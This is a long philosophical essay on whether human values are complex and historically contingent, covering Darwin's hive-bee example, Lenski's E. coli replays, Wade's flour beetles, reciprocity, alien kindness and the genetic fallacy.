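We can't use heritability to estimate how long a description of human values would be. It measures differences between people, so a value that everyone shared for genetic reasons would have a heritability of zero. Miller's evidence bears on length indirectly. He notes that most psychological traits depend on a great many genes with tiny effects. According to Hledík and colleagues, under these conditions a genome can hold a lot of information that is hard to detect. The innate part of our values may therefore need a longer description than shard theorists suppose.

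### Would people keep all these values?

Wei Dai has a different objection, which would apply even if human drives were as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks. Some people with Tourette syndrome curse at random, and some people get addicted to gambling very easily. A complete description of their brains would include these tendencies, but hardly anyone would call them values. Dai thinks that much of what we call our values may be similar. He defines a person's actual values as those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, which she reaches by adjusting her intuitions and principles until they fit together. An evolutionary argument that people have many drives doesn't show that they would endorse many values.

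Dai applies this to boredom, Yudkowsky's own example of something a good future needs. Dai knows he gets bored, but he sometimes wishes he didn't, and he sees no clear reason to turn the emotion into a goal. When he asks himself why a future of endless repetition seems bad, he finds that he dislikes things that are too easy. He suspects this dislike comes from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which he doesn't think is a good basis for deciding what the future should be.

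Dai's critics answered that many desires survive reflection because they support themselves. Someone who wants to protect her children will also want to keep wanting to, since otherwise they would be less safe. Learning that kin selection explains her love probably won't make her want to lose it. One could object that false beliefs can support themselves too, and that this is no reason to keep them. But a person has to use some of her values to reflect on her values, and it is hard to see why she would give up the ones she cares about most.

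They also pointed out that the supposedly simple alternatives aren't very simple. Any program that maximises happiness, as utilitarians want, would have to specify what counts as happiness in a brain or a computer, whether two exact copies of a mind count twice, whether the total or the average matters, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Dai replied that this may show that every set of values is complex, but doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure.

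Reflection may also lead people to different conclusions. Someone who is strongly attracted to simple principles may reject any intuition that conflicts with them, while someone who distrusts simple principles may keep nearly all of her intuitions. Dai thinks the first person could end up with simple values without making a mistake. If so, values may need a long description for some people but not for others.

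Those who think human values are complex say the burden of proof is on those who think they are simple. They argue that only a few of all possible sets of values are simple and nobody designed humans to have one of those, so without special evidence we should expect ours to be complex. Mathematics gives this some support, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. One sceptic asked why we should assume that simplicity is rare, when much of mathematics is simple.

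Human drives come from mechanisms that evolved to solve separate problems with whatever cues were available. The drives aren't a random selection from all the possibilities, but nothing in that process would have made them reduce to one rule. This is a good reason to presume that our values aren't simple. It doesn't prove that they are complex, because reflection might remove much of the detail, and there might be a rule that nobody has thought of. Someone who believes in such a rule could overturn the presumption by stating it and showing that people still accept it once they learn what it implies for their children.

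## What does Darwin's hive-bee example show?

A different history might have given us different values, however complex ours are. The classic illustration is Darwin's example of people reared like hive-bees. Cobbe and Sidgwick responded to it, and philosophers still use versions of it.

### The exchange of 1871 to 1874

Darwin used the hive-bee example to qualify his claim, in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex*, that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that hunger is strong but brief and hard to recall afterwards, while attachment to companions lasts. An animal intelligent enough to remember stealing a companion's food would still feel that attachment after its hunger had passed, and so would feel that it should have acted differently.

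This explanation works whatever the social instincts are. Darwin compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. They would still have a conscience, and a woman who had let her brother live would presumably feel guilty.

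Cobbe replied to Darwin within weeks in an essay in *The Theological Review*. The Spectator singled it out in its notice of the journal in April 1871, and she reprinted it in a book the following year. She objected to Darwin's account of conscience, not to evolution itself. According to Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, she found the slow growth of life and intelligence "infinitely more religious" than a sudden creation six thousand years ago. But as Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe*, she held that duty presupposes a moral law, which in turn presupposes a divine lawgiver. She thought the moral sense, as Darwin explained it, gave people no knowledge of such a law, so she called it a provincial prejudice that better-informed beings on Mars would smile at.

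She also feared that people, who already found it hard to be honest and sober, would find it harder once they learned that the rules might not hold for other intelligent beings. This fear seems exaggerated. Fieser points out that an evolved moral sense that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years is stable enough for any human purpose. A man tempted to spend the rent on drink has a reason not to, because his family needs the money, even if intelligent bees would judge differently.

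In 1874, the American philosopher Francis Abbot tried to combine Darwin's theory with Cobbe's unchanging moral law. He argued that the world contains objective moral obligations, and that our ancestors' long experience of it gradually shaped their moral sense to fit them. But bees evolved in the same world, and they kill their brothers despite any law of justice it contains.

Sidgwick was more optimistic about the bees in his June 1872 review of Cobbe's book. He felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" to overpopulation.

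In a note to the 1874 edition of *Descent of Man*, Darwin answered both critics. He told Sidgwick that an intelligent bee might be no milder, since many of the peoples Darwin called savages limited their numbers by killing baby girls, among other practices. He told Cobbe that she had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

Lillehammer thinks the answer to Sidgwick creates a problem for the answer to Cobbe. If serving the community makes the bees' killings right, it would also make infanticide right wherever infanticide served the community. Darwin doesn't show that it never did, and it isn't clear that he would have approved of infanticide in such cases. Catherine Wilson (2009), in *Darwinian Morality*, reports that Darwin regarded infanticide with some sympathy as a means of population control, although he allowed that his standard of the general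 good might need some limits. Darwin never explained when a change in circumstances makes different conduct right and when it only makes people believe it is right, a distinction that Cobbe's objection depended on.

### What bees actually do

Bees inherit their genes in an unusual way, called haplodiploidy. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males, called drones, develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set, from their mother. All of a drone's sperm therefore carry the same genes, so his daughters share the half of their genes that they get from him.

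Two full sisters get identical genes from their father and share, on average, half of the genes they get from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for human sisters. A worker's brother has no father, so he can share only the genes she got from their mother, and on average he has half of those. Her relatedness to him is therefore 1/4.

If this were the whole story, a worker would be three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers, and her readiness to sacrifice the brothers would look easy to explain. But a honeybee queen mates with many drones, often ten or more. Any two of her workers share a mother, which contributes 1/4 to their relatedness. If the queen mated with *n* unrelated males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the chance that two workers also share a father is 1/*n*, and a shared father contributes another 1/2. The average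 relatedness among workers is therefore

*r* = 0.25 + 0.5/*n*.

The average relatedness between sisters is 0.75 if the queen has one mate, 0.5 if she has two, and 0.3 if she has ten. A worker in an ordinary hive is therefore hardly more closely related to her average sister than to her brothers.

The season explains more than relatedness does. Drones gather no food, and they are useful to the colony only because they can mate with young queens from other hives. By autumn hardly any young queens are left to mate with, but the drones still eat honey that the workers need for winter. The workers stop feeding them and drag them outside, where they die of cold and hunger. By Hamilton's rule the workers lose little by this, since a drone who will never mate has almost no reproduction to lose. Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, gives a more accurate version of Darwin's example, in which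 the greatest duty of bee-like women is to "kick their brothers out of the house as winter approaches".

Darwin also wrote that queens kill their daughters, but the victims are usually their sisters. The old queen has usually left with a swarm before the new queens emerge, and the first to emerge stings her rivals to death, often while they are still in their cells. Darwin explained both kinds of killing by their benefit to the community. This explanation fits the killing of the drones well, but the young queen benefits at least as much as the community does, since she gets the hive.

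### What are we supposed to imagine?

Lillehammer notes that Darwin didn't make clear whether the people in his example still have a human nature. Perhaps they are ordinary humans raised in something like a hive, with one mother, thousands of sisters and not enough food for the winter. Or perhaps their ancestors also evolved there, so they have the instincts of bees.

If only the upbringing changes, Darwin's prediction is doubtful. A human brother is as closely related to his sister as another sister would be, and he can fetch water and look after babies. Growing up together is also one of the cues that make people care for their siblings. These women might still think it their duty to kill their brothers, since human societies have taught people to do terrible things to their relatives, but being raised in a hive wouldn't by itself make that likely. If their instincts change as well, the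 prediction is much easier to believe, but then the example is about a different species and doesn't show that human beings would have had that morality if they had lived differently.

It is also unclear whether the bee-people would disagree with us. British and French drivers keep to different sides of the road, but they don't disagree about how to avoid accidents. If the bee-people kill their brothers only because everyone would otherwise starve, they may share Darwin's standard, the good of the community, and apply it in harsher circumstances. They would then have the same basic values as us but different particular duties. But if they think a brother's life doesn't matter even when there is plenty of honey, they do disagree with us.

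Even then, it remains open whether one side is mistaken. A moral realist can say that killing one's brother is wrong for anyone and that the bee-people have failed to recognize this. Ruse considers a different view, on which morality depends on the nature of the creatures it applies to. On this view, "ant-people" really ought to kill their brothers and humans ought not to, so two species could hold opposite views about fratricide and both be right. Darwin seems to have thought something similar about bees.

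Sidgwick's reply raises the question of whether the bee-people would change their minds on reflection. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who became Darwin's best-known defender, later wrote of the hive in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* that "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights." A bee who held that view might still decide to rear fewer drones, because feeding them all summer and then throwing them out wastes honey. That would be a milder solution, but she would have chosen it to save honey. To choose it for her brother's sake, she would have to care about him, or reason would have to convince her that his good counts as much as hers. Sidgwick thought reason could do this.

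Darwin's evidence about infanticide doesn't refute Sidgwick. Sidgwick was talking about a superior bee, and many human societies that once accepted infanticide later condemned it. It is hard to say whether they did so because they reasoned better or because food became easier to get.

Lillehammer suggests that our judgement of the bees should depend on what would happen if they stopped killing. If their society would be just as stable without it, the killing causes pointless suffering, and we could reasonably think they were wrong. But if they would die out without it, we might have to admit that our moral sense, which developed in very different conditions, gives us no clear answer.

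### Contingency and inflexibility

Cobbe thought the example discredited human morality as well as the bees'. The contingency challenge is a version of her objection, with the added point that our beliefs would have changed even if the moral facts had stayed the same. Lillehammer contrasts it with an inflexibility challenge, that in some circumstances we would have had the same moral beliefs even if they had been false.

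A thermometer can fail through inflexibility or contingency. It is inflexible if its needle is stuck at 20 degrees, because it will give the same reading even in a blizzard. Its reading is contingent if it depends on which factory made the thermometer, because thermometers from different factories will give different readings in the same room. In both cases the reading doesn't depend on the temperature in the way it should. Lillehammer calls this kind of failure in our beliefs a tracking failure.

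Darwin's bees illustrate contingency. They evolve differently from us and reach the opposite belief about killing brothers, while the moral facts stay the same. To illustrate inflexibility, we would need a world in which people evolved just as they did but killing one's brother really was a duty. Selection would presumably still have made siblings fond of each other, so people would still think killing a brother was wrong. Many people find this case hard to make sense of, because they doubt that killing one's brother could be a duty merely because the moral facts were different. That may be why writers usually start with a different species.

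In his book on the evolution of morality, Joyce sides with Cobbe. He finds it unclear why Darwin trusted a moral sense that had developed under the influence of the British Empire, and he asks whether Darwin would call the bee-people's killings irrational. As Lillehammer reconstructs his argument, killing one's brother is wrong and would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. If we had evolved differently, we would all have approved of it. Evolution is therefore an unreliable source of moral beliefs, and we have no reason to be confident in ours unless they come from a better source. Cobbe believed that they came from God. Joyce doesn't, so he shares her doubts but can't resolve them as she did.

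The argument has force only against someone who thinks moral truths are the same for bees and humans. Someone who thinks the bee-people would be right to kill their brothers can accept that evolution would have changed our beliefs without making them false.

Lillehammer also considers a reply that draws on Sidgwick, who compared moral principles to mathematical ones. If we had evolved more like bees, we might never have understood geometry, but that is no reason to doubt geometry now. The comparison is imperfect because a species without geometry would be ignorant of it, whereas the bee-people have a moral belief that contradicts ours and feel as sure of it as we do of ours.

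### Aliens, lions and ant-people

Later writers have replaced the bees with other species. In a 1986 article, *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and E. O. Wilson imagined intelligent aliens who sincerely regard cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly moral. They used the case to argue that moral rules have no foundation outside the nature of the species that follows them. The aliens avoid one problem with Darwin's example, since they clearly aren't humans with an unusual upbringing. But they are weaker evidence than the bees, because bees are real and Ruse and Wilson could give the aliens any values they liked. Describing such a species is easier than showing that its members could live together long enough to become intelligent.

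The philosopher Sharon Street drew examples from real animals in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). A male lion who takes over a pride often kills cubs fathered by other males. Street suggested that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She also imagined people who had evolved more like bonobos or social insects. Her examples concern the basic tendency to feel that something is called for, which she thought selection had influenced more directly than our considered moral judgements. She could therefore allow that intelligent lions might reason their way to a different view, but still hold that they would start from feelings very different from ours. The examples form part of her argument that moral realists can't easily explain why evolution would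 have led us to the moral truth.

How worrying these cases are depends partly on how easily we could have turned out that way. The ancestors of humans and bees separated more than half a billion years ago, so evolution would have had to go very differently for us to live in hives. Bonobos are much closer relatives, so a morality like theirs seems a more realistic alternative. It would also be less shocking, since bonobos differ from us most obviously in how freely they have sex, and human societies already disagree about sexual freedom.

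Ruse has since described a case that involves only humans. He imagines people exactly like us who, through some accident of culture, believe they ought to hate their neighbours. They know their neighbours feel obliged to hate them too, so the two sides negotiate and get along. He names this morality after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state who dealt with the Soviet Union in the 1950s. If loving one's neighbour were an objective duty, these people could live their whole lives without finding out. Ruse thinks this is absurd, because an objective morality ought to be accessible to everyone whatever their culture, and he concludes that there isn't one. But for most of history nobody knew that germs cause disease, though it was still an objective fact. Ruse needs to explain why moral facts, unlike facts about germs, couldn't stay hidden from a whole society.

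## Would another run of evolution have produced similar values?

Darwin's bees and Street's lions show that we can imagine intelligent animals with values unlike ours, but not how likely evolution was to produce them. If almost every history that leads to intelligence also leads to something like human kindness, then it hardly matters that our history could have gone differently. Biologists have long argued about how repeatable evolution is, and some have tested this by running evolution several times in the laboratory.

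### Chance and dependence

A contingency can mean an event that probably won't happen, such as one a family saves money for. Biologists often use the word differently. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) explains that an event can also be contingent because it depends on an earlier event, and that it may be very likely once the earlier event has happened.

Parental love could depend on history in this way without being a fluke. If infants are helpless for years, selection will almost certainly favour parents who look after them. But our ancestors might never have had such helpless infants. Sea turtles, for example, bury their eggs on a beach and leave, and their young survive in sufficient numbers without parental affection.

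Evolution depends on its history partly because mutations interact. Many mutations help only in combination with others. For example, stronger flight muscles are no use to an animal without wings. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones.

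### Gould and Conway Morris

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

Blount, Lenski and Losos note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described his thought experiment of replaying evolution inconsistently. Sometimes the replay starts from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes he changes a small detail first. If identical starts lead to different results, chance must be responsible, but if the results differ only when the starting conditions do, evolution could be perfectly predictable and still depend on its history.

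The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks replays of evolution would look much alike. His evidence is convergent evolution, such as the streamlined shape shared by tuna and dolphins. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, once among the marsupials of South America. Conway Morris's *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) adds that bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. He concludes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

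It is hard to tell how much such a list proves, because we know which predators evolved sabre teeth but not how many others hunted similar prey and never did. Blount and colleagues point out that one could draw up an equally long list of animals that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses and the human family. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and the animals that evolved there, such as kiwis, flightless parrots and giant snails, were not copies of the missing mammals.

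Even animals that do the same job may do it differently. Woodpeckers hammer into wood with their beaks and pull out grubs with their long tongues. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws a hole with its teeth and hooks the grub out with a thin, flexible finger. The motives behind the same behavior could differ too. Human parents feed a baby because they love her, but many birds will feed any gaping mouth in the nest, including a cuckoo chick's.

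Closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, partly because they start with similar genes. Empathy in chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence about what would evolve on another planet.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started a small version of the replay that Gould thought nobody could ever run. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes the experiment, which began with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers move one hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

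After more than 65,000 generations, the populations had changed in many of the same ways. All twelve grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. Mutations had often affected the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Six populations had also evolved much higher mutation rates.

Unlike the others, one population evolved to feed on citrate, which is also in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Some of its cells began to use citrate shortly before generation 31,500. Their descendants became much better at it, and after generation 33,000 the population grew several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven populations had managed this after 30 years.

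The ability may have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, the researchers revived frozen cells from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Only cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again.

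In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from 60 cells that lived in the first 15,000 generations. Later cells were significantly more likely to produce citrate-users, but still did so very rarely. The ability therefore depended on both earlier mutations and a good deal of luck.

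Competition also delayed the evolution of citrate use. The ability would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but other mutations were improving growth on glucose so quickly that a cell with such a small advantage would probably have been outcompeted. Some of those improvements then made the ability harmful. By the time further mutations had made it useful again, competition had slowed, and weak citrate-users could survive long enough to improve. Other researchers have since obtained citrate-users through intense selection and found the same kinds of mutation. The ability was hard to evolve under Lenski's conditions, but not necessarily under others.

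Selection can also erase the effects of history. After 2,000 generations on glucose, researchers took one cell from each of the twelve populations, started three new populations from each, and fed them maltose, a different sugar. At first some grew far better than others, but after 1,000 generations they were all about equally fit.

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 such studies, covering 17 species. Fitness usually rose in much the same way in every population, while the traits and genes behind it varied more. Populations were less likely to converge the longer they had evolved apart. Bacteria don't have values, but values are part of how animals achieve fitness, so we should expect them to vary more between replays than fitness does.

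### What happened to Wade's beetles?

An experiment on flour beetles shows how differently animals can respond to the same selection. In the 1960s, some biologists thought that animals limit their breeding so that their group doesn't run out of food. Critics replied that animals that held back would leave fewer offspring than those that didn't, so restraint would die out. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) created conditions in which whole groups could succeed or fail. Every 37 days he founded new populations, some from the groups with the most adults and others from the groups with the fewest. After nine rounds, the populations he had selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those he had selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

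Yudkowsky retold this experiment in 2007 as a warning against expecting evolution to do what humans would find nice. In his version, the adult beetles in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", instead of restraining their breeding.

Readers who compared this with Wade's paper found it only partly right. On average, adults from the small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control beetles, which had evolved without selection between groups. This surprised Wade too, so he looked at the small populations one by one. Some ate more of their young than the controls did. In others, the young took longer to develop or the females laid fewer eggs. The small populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. The readers found no mention in the paper of a preference for female larvae. One added that if some populations had been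 eating mainly females, their sex ratios should have differed, and Wade's table didn't seem to show this.

Yudkowsky was right that selecting for small groups can produce cannibals, which is enough to refute anyone who expected only peaceful restraint. But it also produced beetles that laid fewer eggs, which is close to what he said it would not do. (They presumably weren't holding back for the sake of the group. They were just less fertile.)

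The variety of the beetles' responses is more relevant to human values than their cannibalism. The beetles belonged to one species, lived in the same laboratory and faced the same selection, yet within nine rounds they had evolved several ways to keep their numbers down. Similarly, if two alien species each needed its members to live together peacefully, one might evolve to love its neighbours and the other to fear punishment.

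### Does cooperation keep evolving?

The best case for convergence in values comes from reciprocity, which can pay for any two animals that meet repeatedly, not only for hunters who share meat. Suppose that at each meeting each can help the other, at a cost *c* to itself and with a benefit *b* to the other. After every meeting there is a chance *w* that they will meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings in total. If each helps until the other cheats, both gain *b* − *c* at every meeting. An animal that cheats at the first meeting gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if

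(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*,

which simplifies to *wb* > *c*.

The condition for reciprocal cooperation to evolve has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another meeting in place of relatedness. It isn't specific to primates and should apply on any planet where creatures meet repeatedly and can tell who has cheated them.

Very different organisms on Earth do cooperate in this way. Vampire bats that have fed well bring up blood for hungry companions, and give more to those that have fed them before. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, though they prefer to eat the mucus that protects the skin. A larger fish that gets bitten will often swim away and use another cleaner next time. Bacteria in soybean roots supply the plant with nitrogen. If they stop, the plant reduces their oxygen and they reproduce less.

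However, the formula shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will start. If everyone else always cheats, a lone helper loses *c* at its first meeting with each partner and gets nothing back. A population of cheats can therefore be as stable as a population of helpers, and which of the two evolves may depend on history.

The soybean also shows that cooperation doesn't require kindness, since a plant can reward its bacteria without liking them. Friendship makes humans cooperate, but other creatures might cooperate by tracking what they owe each other. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. They might have evolved to sense exactly how much ancestry they share with another individual, such as 50 per cent or 12.5 per cent, and to form other alliances only by explicit agreement. Such aliens could be scrupulously honest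 with their partners and not care about anyone else.

Reciprocity probably explains a good part of everyday morality, such as keeping promises, but it gives nobody a reason to help those who can never help or harm them in return. Partner choice leaves such individuals worse off, because it rewards favoring partners who could go elsewhere. Cleaner fish tend to serve visiting fish that can choose among several cleaners before resident fish that can't. Many people think we owe something to cows, strangers' children and people too ill ever to repay us. A species could solve every problem of cooperation between equals without feeling any of these obligations.

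### Would aliens be kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares think concern for everyone may be rare, even among intelligent species that evolved. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. The figure isn't an estimate, and they say they are unsure how often kindness would evolve.

Soares has suggested elsewhere that humans might have developed broad sympathies because our ancestors needed allies outside their families and weren't clever enough to calculate exactly what each act of friendship was worth. On his account, they then became powerful too quickly for selection to narrow those sympathies again. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that most aliens would not be glad to meet us, though some would be friendly.

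Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, challenged this way of thinking in a 2023 exchange with Soares. They mainly discussed whether a powerful AI would spare humanity, but some of the arguments concern evolved minds in general. By kindness, Christiano meant spending at least a tiny share of one's resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want, which is much less demanding than universal concern. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth. For a civilisation with a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a millionth would be a hundred thousand stars. Christiano said he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, but he objected to the confidence that it would almost never be.

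Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a long list of accidents, including empathy, the exchange of favours and religion, and he takes the length of the list to show how unusual we are. One of Christiano's arguments is that the length suggests the opposite, because each accident seems to have added some kindness independently of the others, and other species would have had accidents of their own.

The disagreement depends on whether kindness needs all of its causes or only some of them. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an even chance of occurring in a given species. If kindness needs all ten, about one species in a thousand will be kind. If any three are enough, about 95 per cent will be. Yudkowsky and Soares trace universal concern to certain instincts and a particular religion that built on them. That history looks more like the evolution of citrate use, in which later steps depended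 on earlier ones. Slight kindness seems easier to reach by several routes, so it could be common even if universal concern is rare.

Soares replied that most of the many ways to care about what weaker creatures want would not be good for them. For example, someone could grant their wishes before they were wise enough to wish for the right things. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien species, we would be more inclined to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted. Christiano answered that people who really wanted to help would notice if the aliens hated the help, and would try something else. This is a good answer when the harm is obvious, such as killing the aliens, but a weaker one when they agree to every step and end up in a situation they would never have chosen.

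### Learning from one species

We know of only one species that debates its obligations to others, but a single case is still evidence. Suppose we don't know whether kindness evolves in 90 per cent of intelligent species or in 1 per cent. Finding that the only species we can examine is kind multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 90. Someone who started out undecided should now be almost sure that kindness is common, while someone who started out 99 per cent sure that it was rare should now think the two figures about equally likely.

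Human kindness is a single case, but it seems to be fair evidence. Christiano points out that any species, kind or not, would want to know whether a more powerful one was going to kill it, so we don't ask about kindness only because we happen to be kind. If we asked whether aliens like ice cream, by contrast, the question would come from our own peculiar tastes, and our liking ice cream would not be fair evidence. The remaining disagreement is about how unlikely kindness was to begin with.

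Other animals may help show whether another run of evolution would have produced similar values. In one experiment, African grey parrots passed tokens to a neighbour who could exchange them for food, although they got nothing for it at the time. Our last common ancestor with parrots lived more than 300 million years ago, so this willingness to help probably evolved separately from ours. But blue-headed macaws, which are also clever parrots, gave away hardly any tokens in the same experiment. We would need to test many such species, including those that don't help, to find out which conditions lead to helping. Even then, helping a neighbour get food isn't the same as showing concern for a weaker species.

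Researchers could also test Soares's conditions in computer simulations, where evolution can run thousands of times. They could give some populations an exact memory for favours and relatives and others only a rough one, and see which populations helped individuals who could never repay the help. The results would depend on what the programmers had built in, and we couldn't learn from them how many planets are like the simulation. But they could show whether a rough memory is enough to produce concern for the weak, or whether that concern requires a longer series of accidents.

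## When is it a fallacy to judge a value by its origin?

If another run of evolution would have produced clever animals with no concern for the weak, someone might conclude that our own concern is an accident we may as well drop. A common reply is that this commits the genetic fallacy, since it judges a value merely by its origin. But people routinely judge beliefs by their origins, often rightly. A patient who learns that her diagnosis came from someone else's blood sample would be foolish to ignore that.

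### The dream and the smoking ban

Boudry credits the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who published a logic textbook in 1934. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates its first use to the 1920s or 1930s and explains that it originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Ward (2010) explains in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that Reichenbach left it to psychologists and historians to describe how a physicist finds a theorem, and treated whether the facts support the theorem as a separate matter.

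The usual example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, the dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Chemists had to test the idea, and the tests supported it. Anyone who still rejected the ring because the idea came from a dream would be committing the genetic fallacy.

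Boudry gives an example closer to ethics. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and when other countries considered similar bans, the tobacco industry made sure people knew it. But overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and we would have learned this even if the Nazi party had never existed.

### When the origin matters

In both examples we have other evidence. Often we don't, and then the source may be most of what we have to go on. Suppose a known liar says he saw your stolen bicycle outside the station. You have only his word, so his record matters. But if he argues that the bicycle can't be at the station because it is in your hall, you can check the hall regardless of his record. Fallacy Files makes this distinction between testimony and argument.

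We treat instruments the same way as witnesses. In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that if the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, we can't check the millions of positions it has searched. We trust the move because it came from a program and we know how that program works.

Klement sorts the cases by how reliable the source is. If a process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, that is a good reason to accept a belief it produces. For example, a person with normal eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight is very probably right. If the process is haphazard, the belief's origin gives us no reason to accept or reject it. Only a process that produces mostly false beliefs gives us a reason to think the belief false, and such processes are rare. Klement's example is teenagers who are determined to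 believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. It is therefore easier to use a belief's origin to support it than to refute it.

Yudkowsky holds that a belief's origin matters until better evidence replaces it. A belief's original cause is different from its present standing, which depends on all the evidence now known for and against it. The morning after Kekulé dreamed of a ring structure for benzene, a colleague could fairly have said that a dream was no reason to believe in it. The dream stopped mattering once there was enough experimental evidence for the ring.

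Yudkowsky adds that people are bad at finding new evidence for a belief once its original source is discredited. Many who grow up believing that God wrote the Bible, and later stop believing it, remain sure that it contains indispensable moral wisdom. He thinks they should doubt whatever they accepted only because the Bible said it, without assuming the opposite. If every idea from a discredited source still seems right to them afterwards, they probably haven't examined those ideas carefully.

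This advice is harder to follow in ethics than in chemistry. A former believer who wonders whether stealing is really wrong can set the Bible aside and consult her own sense of right and wrong. If she then suspects that sense too, because of how it evolved, it isn't obvious what she could check it against. Chemists who have never heard of the dream can test benzene, but people usually defend one moral conviction by appealing to others, which may have the same origin.

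### The belief pill

Joyce argues that discovering a belief's bad origin can cast doubt on the belief without showing it to be false. In an example from his 2006 book, which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, you have always believed that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. You then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe exactly this, and that another pill makes people believe he won. Joyce says this discovery should put your belief "on the dubious list".

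Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a reliable eyewitness account of Napoleon riding into Brussels in triumph. Learning about the pill gives you reason to stop being confident that Napoleon lost, but no reason to believe that he won. The reasonable response is to look it up. Once you have read in any decent history book that he lost, the pill no longer matters, because you have independent evidence for your belief.

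Evolution may have given people only the capacity for moral judgement, so it isn't much like a pill that installs a single belief. Joyce therefore also imagines a pill that gives people the concept of Napoleon, after which random events around them determine what they believe about him. These beliefs seem just as dubious as the one the first pill installed.

Sinclair points out that we think the pills have nothing to do with the truth about Napoleon because we already know he was a man who lived and died long before we were given them. If a pill gave people beliefs about what was in the pill, we couldn't dismiss those beliefs so quickly. We have to assume something about a subject to say that a process has nothing to do with the truth about it, and this holds for morality as well.

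### The same point in numbers

Suppose your neighbour believes that the last bus tonight is not running. Her belief is evidence to the extent that she would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance she believes it if it is true) / (chance she believes it if it is false).

Before you spoke to her, you thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the bus was off, which makes the odds 1 to 4. You assume she read the notice at the stop. Suppose that people who read the notice come to believe the bus is off in 90 per cent of cases when it is off and in 10 per cent of cases when it is running. The fraction is then 90/10, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and you should be about 69 per cent sure that the bus is off.

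Then she tells you she never went near the stop. She asked a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, and we can suppose it says yes half the time whether or not the bus is running. The fraction is now 1, so her belief leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and you are back at 20 per cent. Your confidence has dropped by 49 points, although you have learned nothing about the bus. You now think it is probably running, but only because you thought so before she spoke, so if you had started at 50 per cent, you would have returned to 50.

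You would have evidence that she is wrong only if her source misled her. Perhaps her brother enjoys making her walk home, and he persuades her that the bus is off on 90 per cent of the days when it is running and on 10 per cent of the days when it isn't. The fraction is then one ninth, the odds that the bus is off fall to 1 to 36, and you can be about 97 per cent sure that your bus is running.

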